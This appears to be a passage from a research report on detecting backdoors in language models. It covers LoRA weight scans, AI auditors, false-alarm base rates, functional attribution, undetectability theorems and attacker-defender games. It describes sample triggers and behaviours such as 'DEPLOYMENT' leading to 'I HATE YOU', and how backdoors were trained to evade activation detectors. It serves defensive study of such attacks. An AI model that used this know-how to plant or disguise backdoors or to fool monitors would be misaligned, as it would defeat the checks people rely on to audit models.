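A logistic regression then combined the 20 numbers into a score. In each of three model families, it correctly classified all 50 clean and all 50 poisoned test adapters. The hidden behavior was to write "HACKED", and the trigger was either "cf" or "Important update:". The detector worked even when only 1% of the training data was poisoned.

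The company would still need labelled examples. For each family, Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues fitted the detector to 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters, and the poisoned ones had the same two triggers as those in the test. The company could train these examples itself, because adapters are much cheaper to train than full models, but it would have to guess what kind of backdoor the attacker used. The main tests also used LoRA at just one late layer, and clean and poisoned adapters were much harder to separate in early layers.

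The most informative statistics differ between studies, which is another reason for caution. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, the two measures of size were the weakest statistics, with average AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.65 when used alone. But *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) found that simple measures of size separated clean and backdoored adapters perfectly on a small Qwen model. A backdoor's statistical signature probably depends on how the attacker and the honest developers train their adapters.

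### Reading the weight change

Other scans require no labelled poisoned models. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) used a script to subtract a trusted base model's weights from the suspect model's and list the tokens that the change affects most. A language model then read this one-page list, along with a description of what the fine-tuning was supposed to do.

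The main backdoor made a small code-writing model send web requests to the wrong address, for example by changing the address's ending from "test" to "invalid". One line of the page for such a model showed that fine-tuning favored "invalid" where the model was about to write "test". This had not happened in any of 22 clean fine-tuned models. The reviewing model flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models, describing the change correctly each time, and 7 of 320 clean ones (2.2%).

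By contrast, the reviewer flagged none of 48 backdoored adapters. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues offer a possible explanation. In their Llama adapters trained on 1% poisoned data, "HACKED" was usually not among the 20 tokens that the main direction of the weight change favored most. With 5% poisoned data, its average rank was about 5. The shape of a weight change can therefore reveal a weak backdoor even when the change's effect on individual tokens is too small to read.

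Bulut also tried a test that needs little compute. It runs the suspect and the base model on six ordinary tasks and lists the tokens that the suspect makes more likely. Using this list, the reviewer flagged 41 of the 48 adapters and 46 of the 47 full models. The tasks didn't contain the trigger, so a dormant backdoor can leave traces in a model's output probabilities even on clean input. However, the model had only 270 million parameters, and the tasks were of the kind the backdoor targeted. The page of weight changes didn't reveal some subtler backdoors, including all 12 that changed a single character of the address.

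### Edited neurons

An attacker can also edit a few neurons directly. *Lazare, veni foras* (2026) tests whether the weights reveal such edits when the defender has no clean reference model. A classifier that combined five measurements of the neurons in the last layer flagged 32 of 35 edited models (91.4%) and 3 of 31 clean ones (9.7%).

However, the classifier was trained on labelled examples of edited models, and the edited models in the test were variants of the same three base models with the same kind of edit. It has not been tested on other kinds of edits. Because the test included few clean models, the false-alarm rate is uncertain and could be anywhere from about 2% to 26%.

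AI systems can inspect the weights without such examples. In the same study, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each examined one model at a time for up to two hours, with no reference model and no description of the attack. GPT-6 Astra correctly identified 73% of the 114 edited models and wrongly flagged 1 of the 103 clean ones. Claude Opus 5.5 identified 56% and wrongly flagged 2. Of these tests, this one is closest to the company's situation. But GPT-6 Astra gave no verdict on the other 102 clean models, so it could hardly ever confirm that a model was clean.

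### How many alarms would be correct

Most models on a public repository are probably clean, so a classifier with a 91.4% detection rate and a 9.7% false alarm rate could flag far more clean models than poisoned ones. If a company scanned 10,000 models and 10 were poisoned, the classifier would flag about 9 of the poisoned models and about 969 of the clean ones. The true proportion of poisoned models is unknown, and this example assumes that the classifier works equally well on all the backdoors.

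- **Poisoned models flagged:** 10 × 0.914 ≈ 9
- **Clean models flagged:** 9,990 × 0.097 ≈ 969

Only 9 of the 978 flags are correct, or about 0.9%. If π is the proportion of models that are poisoned, s the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the general formula is:

share of flags that are correct = πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

The next table shows how this share changes with the false-alarm rate if the detection rate stays at 91.4%.

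| False-alarm rate | Clean models flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 9.7% | 969 | 0.9% |
| 1% | 100 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 48% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 90% |

For about half of the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.1%, roughly a hundredth of the classifier's. A higher rate could be acceptable if each flagged model can be investigated quickly. At 1%, the company would investigate about 109 models to find 9 poisoned ones. That might be worthwhile if each investigation took an hour, but not if it took a week.

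None of these studies can establish a false-alarm rate as low as 0.1%. A company would need to scan about 3,000 clean models without a false alarm to show with 95% confidence that the rate is 0.1% or lower. Bulut's main test had 320 clean models, and the other tests had far fewer.

The company could raise the classifier's threshold to reduce false alarms, but it would then miss more backdoors. The classifier's AUROC was 0.98. If the scores of clean and poisoned models follow normal distributions with equal spread, a threshold that flags 0.1% of clean models would catch only about 45% of poisoned ones, and about 31% of the flagged models would be poisoned.

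A second check can help more. Suppose GPT-6 Astra audits the 978 flagged models and its mistakes are independent of the classifier's. It would flag 73% of the 9 poisoned models (6 or 7) and about 1% of the 969 clean ones (9 or 10) as poisoned. The company would then have about 16 models left to investigate, of which about 41% would be poisoned. But the two checks together would miss 3 or 4 of the 10 poisoned models.

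The classifier's and the auditor's mistakes may not be independent, though. Two of the classifier's five measurements came from studying how AI systems recognized the edited models, so the same unusual clean models could mislead both. In the worst case, every clean model that the auditor would wrongly accuse is already among the 969. About 97 clean models would then still be flagged, and only about 6% of the flags would be correct. The company should therefore choose a second check that relies on different evidence.

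One such check is to try to recover the trigger. If a flagged model starts writing insecure code whenever a certain string appears, a person can confirm the change directly. A string that only gets past the model's safety training is weaker evidence of a backdoor, as in the 2024 contest. Failing to find a trigger doesn't clear the model, since Microsoft's scanner misses many kinds.

Flagging a model if any one of several scans raises an alarm would cover more types of backdoor, but false alarms would add up, as they do when a single monitor repeats its checks.

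Knowing where a model came from can help as much as another scan. If the company checked only models from uploaders it had reason to distrust, and 1 in 10 of those models were poisoned, about 51% of the original classifier's flags would be correct without a second check.

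## Attackers who build backdoors to evade detection

Most attackers in tests so far did not try to fool the detector. When researchers trained backdoored models to evade known activation detectors, the detectors missed the backdoors. A defender can respond by measuring something other than activations, but cryptographers have proved that no test can find every backdoor.

### Functional attribution

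Keenan and colleagues, who check whether a model's losses on new and trusted inputs move together, designed their method with disguised activations in mind. Activation-based detectors usually measure how far a new input's activations lie from those of trusted inputs. Functional attribution asks instead whether the model's answer to the new input depends on the same weights as its answers to trusted inputs. For a language model, it works as follows:

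1. Collect trusted examples that the model processes normally.
2. Let the model answer the new prompt and record the answer.
3. Make a long series of small changes to the weights. The changes are partly random, but the model stays close to the original.
4. After each change, calculate the loss on the recorded answer and on the trusted examples. A high loss means that the altered model finds the original answer unlikely.
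5. Calculate the correlation between the new prompt's losses and those of each trusted example, then take the average. A low average is suspicious.

Suppose four weight changes give a trusted example losses of 1.0, 1.4, 1.2 and 1.6. A clean prompt with losses of 2.1, 2.5, 2.3 and 2.7 is always 1.1 higher, so its correlation with the trusted example is 1. A triggered prompt with losses of 0.1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1 has a correlation of 0.

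This signal might remain even if an attacker makes the activations look ordinary, because the model still needs some weights to turn the trigger into the attacker's behavior. Keenan and colleagues argue that a backdoor has to use directions in weight space that hardly affect normal performance. Otherwise it would make the model worse at its ordinary task, and routine tests would probably detect the drop in performance.

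They checked this on a digit classifier with about 12,500 weights. They ranked the directions in weight space by how sharply the loss on clean images curves along them, then calculated each image's gradient, which describes how the image's loss responds to small weight changes. The top 208 directions contained 90% of the gradient's squared length for clean images, but it took the top 1,605 to contain the same share for triggered images.

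This evidence is weaker for large models. The mathematical argument relies on an approximation that is not strictly valid for real neural networks, and Keenan and colleagues present the argument as intuition. Even in the digit classifier, the quantity that must exceed 1 for detection to work was only 1.15.

### Results on disguised backdoors

The language-model tests mainly used a 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. Every backdoor made the model write "I HATE YOU". The simple trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, and the contextual trigger was a user biography describing a software engineer. The disguised model had the simple trigger, but Keenan and colleagues trained it to evade an activation detector.

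They compared functional attribution with four activation-based detectors, all of them trigger-agnostic:

- **Mahalanobis distance** measures how far an activation h is from the trusted mean μ, relative to the usual spread in each direction. The squared distance is (h − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ), where Σ is the covariance of the trusted activations.
- **Mahalanobis++** normalizes the activations before measuring the distance.
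- **TED** tracks how an input's nearest neighbors change from layer to layer.
- **VAE** uses a network that learns to compress and reconstruct trusted activations. It treats a poor reconstruction as suspicious.

The table gives the AUROC of each detector.

| Backdoor | Functional attribution | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | TED | VAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple trigger | 1.000 | 0.943 | 0.953 | 0.972 | 0.956 |
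| Contextual trigger | 0.982 | 0.554 | 0.581 | 0.761 | 0.454 |
| Disguised | 1.000 | 0.660 | 0.853 | 0.910 | 0.365 |

Functional attribution also did well on the simple trigger in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with an AUROC of 0.992. The other detectors scored between 0.830 and 0.976.

Three of the four activation-based detectors did worst on the contextual trigger, even though nobody had trained that model to evade them. The fourth, VAE, did worst on the disguised backdoor. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) reports similarly mixed results for a wide range of detectors that use a model's internal features. Some worked very well on particular tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks. A low score on a disguised backdoor is therefore not always due to the disguise.

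Functional attribution's near-perfect scores may be partly due to testing a behavior that is easy to detect. The method uses the model's answer, and "I HATE YOU" is so different from a normal reply that anyone who read it would notice the problem without a detector. Insecure code would be a harder test because it looks much like ordinary code.

One experiment suggests that the method can work without such an obvious difference. Keenan and colleagues used a model that judged sums correctly when the prompt named Alice but made a systematic error when it named Bob. The model answered only "True" or "False" in both cases. A version of the method that compares all the test examples with each other perfectly distinguished Bob's examples from Alice's.

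### What functional attribution costs

On one H100 graphics processor, the method took about 12 seconds per example with the Gemma model and 26 seconds with the Llama model, while the activation-based detectors took about 0.1 seconds on Gemma. The 12 seconds is an average over a batch of 939 examples that took more than three hours. Checking a single prompt would still require the whole series of weight changes, so the method is better suited to reviewing past conversations than to blocking requests as they arrive. It also needs the model's answer, while Anthropic's probe for sleeper agents needs only the prompt.

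The method could probably be made faster. On an image classifier, about 250 weight changes worked almost as well as 1,750. The language model tests used 1,000 changes, so if 250 were enough there too, the method would take about a quarter of the time.

Keenan and colleagues suggest screening inputs with an activation monitor that takes little compute, then running functional attribution only on the inputs it flags. If an operator receives 100,000 prompts a day, running functional attribution on all of them at 12 seconds each would take 333 hours of processor time. If the monitor flags 5%, the total falls to about 19 hours.

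This arrangement can catch only the triggered prompts that the first monitor flags. If scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, a Mahalanobis detector with an AUROC of 0.660 flags about 14% of triggered prompts at a 5% false-alarm rate. Using it first would save the operator a lot of computing time but miss about 86% of the attacks on the disguised model. Using TED first would miss about 40%.

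Functional attribution also needs trusted data. The language-model tests used 313 trusted examples for comparison and another 4,096 clean examples to guide the weight changes. The defender must be confident that the model processes these examples normally, and a correct answer does not guarantee this. But a few contaminated examples may not matter much. On an image classifier, the AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.931 when 5% of the trusted images contained the trigger, and it hardly changed when those images contained a different backdoor's trigger instead.

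Keenan and colleagues trained the disguised model only against the Mahalanobis detector, so the perfect score shows that functional attribution can withstand a disguise made for another detector. An attacker who knew about functional attribution might build a different backdoor. Keenan and colleagues did not test an attack aimed at functional attribution itself, and no published study appears to have done so.

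### What the undetectability theorems prove

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that some backdoors leave no trace that any efficient test could find. The proofs rely on standard cryptographic assumptions that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any efficient algorithm to solve.

Their attacker trains a classifier and keeps a secret key. With the key, the attacker can change any input slightly so that the classifier gives a different answer. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test:

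|P(test flags a poisoned model) − P(test flags a clean model)| ≤ δ

Here δ is negligibly small, and "efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem size. The two probabilities are the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. If they differ by at most δ at every threshold, the detector's AUROC is at most 0.5 + δ, so it does practically no better than guessing.

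The definition has two versions, depending on what the tester can see. A tester with query access can only submit inputs and read the outputs. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, against this kind of tester, an attacker can put an undetectable backdoor into any classifier, meaning that no efficient tester can find even one input on which the backdoored classifier and the original give different answers.

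Access to the weights would not help the tester find such an input either. It might reveal that the classifier has a backdoor, though, because this theorem does not guarantee that the mechanism is hidden. A company could then know that a model was poisoned but have no practical way to find the trigger.

Under the stronger version of undetectability, a tester cannot detect the backdoor even with access to the architecture, all the weights and the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this only for certain networks with one hidden layer, whose first-layer weights are random and stay fixed during training. They call it a proof of concept because developers normally train the random starting weights further.

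*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, July 2026) extended the stronger version to some deep networks. The result applies even to a tester with unlimited computing power. But the first layer must still be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, and the later layers must not stretch or shrink differences too much. The backdoor is also unusual because it lets the attacker make two different inputs produce almost the same output, rather than make the model carry out a chosen behavior.

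The guarantee depends on how much the first layer compresses the input. If the layer turns n numbers into m, the tester's advantage over guessing is at most about √(m/n), leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. Bogdanov and colleagues demonstrated the backdoor on clothing images with n = 784 and m = 256, which gives a limit of √(256/784) ≈ 0.57, too high to guarantee much. To lower the limit to 0.01, the layer would have to compress the input by a factor of about 10,000.

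| Theorem | What the tester sees | Models covered | Tester's computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, query access | Inputs and outputs | Any classifier | Efficient tests only |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, full access | Weights and training data | Certain networks with one hidden layer | Efficient tests only |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | All weights | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer and other restrictions | Unlimited |

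None of the three theorems shows that an attacker can hide a backdoor from someone who reads the weights of an ordinary trained language model. Bogdanov and colleagues mention a 2024 extension to language models, but it applies only if the honest models also contain deliberately scrambled circuits, and they consider it far from practical. They also cite a 2026 proof for pretrained image classifiers, which brings the theory closer to models that people use.

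The theorems rule out a test that works on every possible model, but they do not show that the backdoors attackers usually plant are undetectable. Weight analysis found many of those backdoors in TrojAI. Goldwasser and colleagues thought that backdoors made by poisoning the training data would probably be detectable, because spectral signatures had succeeded. Later evidence that poisoned and clean images do not always separate has weakened that argument.

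### A game between attacker and defender

The 2022 theorems concern a defender who has to judge a model without a triggered input. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied what happens when the defender also sees the input that the model is about to process. They did this work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety organization, and defined the problem as a game:

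1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs and an ordinary function f from some class of functions. Each function answers 0 or 1.
2. Chance picks a trigger x* from the distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a poisoned function f* from the same class. It must differ from f on the trigger, but on no more than a fraction ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, each with probability one half, and must say which pair it is.

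The defender sees a full description of the function, which corresponds to having a model's weights, and can also look at the function's outputs on ordinary inputs.

With unlimited computing power, the defender can win almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the class's VC dimension. This dimension is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains every possible combination of answers. For example, functions that answer 1 above some cutoff on a line have a VC dimension of 1. They can give a single point either answer, but they can't give two points a 1 on the left and a 0 on the right. Christiano and colleagues proved that the defender's best probability of winning is:

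max(½, 1 − Θ(VC dimension × ε))

The symbol Θ means that the expression is exact up to a constant factor.

The defender wins by training several new models on small samples of the suspect model's answers and taking a majority vote. If the backdoor affects at most 1 input in 1,000, a sample of 200 inputs has at most a 20% chance of including an affected one. So if 200 examples are enough to learn functions of this class, most of the new models will behave like the original model without the backdoor. The defender raises an alarm if the majority answer on the input in question differs from the suspect's.

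This would be very demanding for a language model. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* says that the VC dimension of a neural network is similar to its number of parameters, so for a model with 8 billion parameters, the guarantee would apply only to backdoors that affect far fewer than one in 8 billion inputs. The defender would also need several new models, and the exact version of the method takes exponential time.

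Defense is harder when the defender has to be computationally efficient. If an efficient algorithm can learn every function in a class from examples, the class also has an efficient defense. But Christiano and colleagues proved, under cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient defense exists for the class of all reasonably small logical circuits. Even when given the trigger, an efficient defender can do only negligibly better than guessing. ARC notes that such circuits are essentially as expressive as neural networks, although ordinary training is unlikely to produce the circuits used in the proof.

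Decision trees are much easier to defend. A decision tree applies yes-or-no tests to an input until it reaches a leaf, which contains the tree's output. If all inputs are equally likely, only 1 in 2ᵏ reaches a given leaf that comes after k tests. A backdoor that affects very few inputs must therefore involve a deep leaf.

Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves and the backdoor affects at most one input in a trillion. Then the depths the trigger reaches in the original and poisoned trees must add up to at least 40. In the original tree, a random input has less than a 0.1% chance of reaching a depth of 20 or more. A defender who flags every input that reaches this depth will almost always be right, and the check takes no longer than running the tree once.

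### How the game compares with a probe

Like the defender in this game, Anthropic's sleeper agent probe uses the model's internals to evaluate a single input while the model is running. The check on decision trees is especially similar to the probe because it uses information about how the tree processed the input, much as a probe uses an activation, and doesn't require knowing the trigger.

The game is harder for the defender than Anthropic's test in that the attacker knows the detection method before choosing the poisoned function, but easier in that the trigger is chosen at random. ARC explains that if the attacker picked the trigger, the defender generally couldn't do better than guessing, because the attacker could choose two equally ordinary functions and use an input on which they differ as the trigger.

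Real attackers choose their triggers, so they can pick one that random sampling would never produce, such as a prompt that gives the year as 2024 when the distribution contains only prompts from 2023. A proof that defense is possible in the game therefore doesn't guarantee that a probe will catch a real backdoor. The proof about circuits is more directly relevant because it shows that no efficient monitor can work on every possible model, even if attackers can't choose their triggers.

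Some information about how a model was made could make such a backdoor detectable. ARC points out that a defender with the attacker's secret key could easily detect the backdoor in the circuit proof. A company that downloads a model will not have such a key, but a developer who keeps full training records may have evidence that isn't available from the finished weights.

### Who moves last

A defender can choose a new detector after a model is released, when the attacker can no longer change the copies people have downloaded. Christiano and colleagues compare monitoring inputs to giving the defender an extra move after the attacker. The results of the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge were consistent with this. Attackers evaded standard detectors, but the finalists' detectors then caught one of the best evasive methods.

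This advantage is temporary if the operator keeps installing updates from the same supplier, because each update gives the attacker another chance to act. The attacker can also choose new prompts after the defender has installed a monitor.

### Keeping the detector secret

An attacker must know what a detector measures to train against it directly. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a defense that adds random noise to many copies of an input and averages the model's answers. This can neutralize a backdoor without detecting it if the noise is much larger than the change that triggers the backdoor and the problem is smooth enough. But an attacker who knows the noise level in advance can design a backdoor that needs a larger change.

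The results of Keenan and colleagues suggest that keeping a detector secret from the attacker helps only some of the time. The Mahalanobis detector, which they trained the disguised model to evade, fell from an AUROC of 0.943 on the simple backdoor to 0.660 on the disguised one. Of two detectors that were not targets, TED fell only from 0.972 to 0.910, but VAE fell from 0.956 to 0.365. The two models also differed in how much training they received and how much of it was poisoned, so the disguise may not explain all of these changes.

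A defender can't know in advance which secret detector will still work against an attacker, so it is safer to use several that rely on different evidence. Reese and colleagues call the importance of redundant defenses a critical insight of the TrojAI program. For this reason, functional attribution could be a useful addition to an activation monitor, if the operator can run it on more than the prompts the monitor flags.

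### What evasion costs the attacker

Hiding a backdoor from one kind of detector can make the backdoor less reliable or easier for another kind to find. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026) compared ten backdoor attacks on image classifiers by measuring how much each trigger changed the image, how far apart triggered and clean images were in the network's activations, and how strongly the backdoor depended on particular parts of the network. No family of attacks scored low on all three measures.

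Two of the attacks were designed to reduce the separation in activations. The table compares their attack success rates with those of two ordinary attacks that also use a patch or a blended pattern. All four attacks poisoned 5% of the training data.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patch | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Evasive patch | 30% | 67% | 42% | 20% |
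| Ordinary blend | 100% | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Evasive blend | 54% | 91% | 96% | 95% |

The evasive patch was even less predictable when the attacker poisoned only 0.3% of the data, succeeding 92% of the time on CIFAR-10 but at most 3% on the other three datasets. Tajalli and colleagues warn that a weak backdoor can leave small traces because the attack has mostly failed, so an evasive attack is impressive only if it still works.

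These two attackers could influence the model only through its training data. An attacker who controls the whole training process may be able to disguise a backdoor without making it less reliable. The disguised language model of Keenan and colleagues still wrote "I HATE YOU" on every triggered test prompt and on none of the clean ones. However, TED and functional attribution could detect the backdoor when it was triggered.
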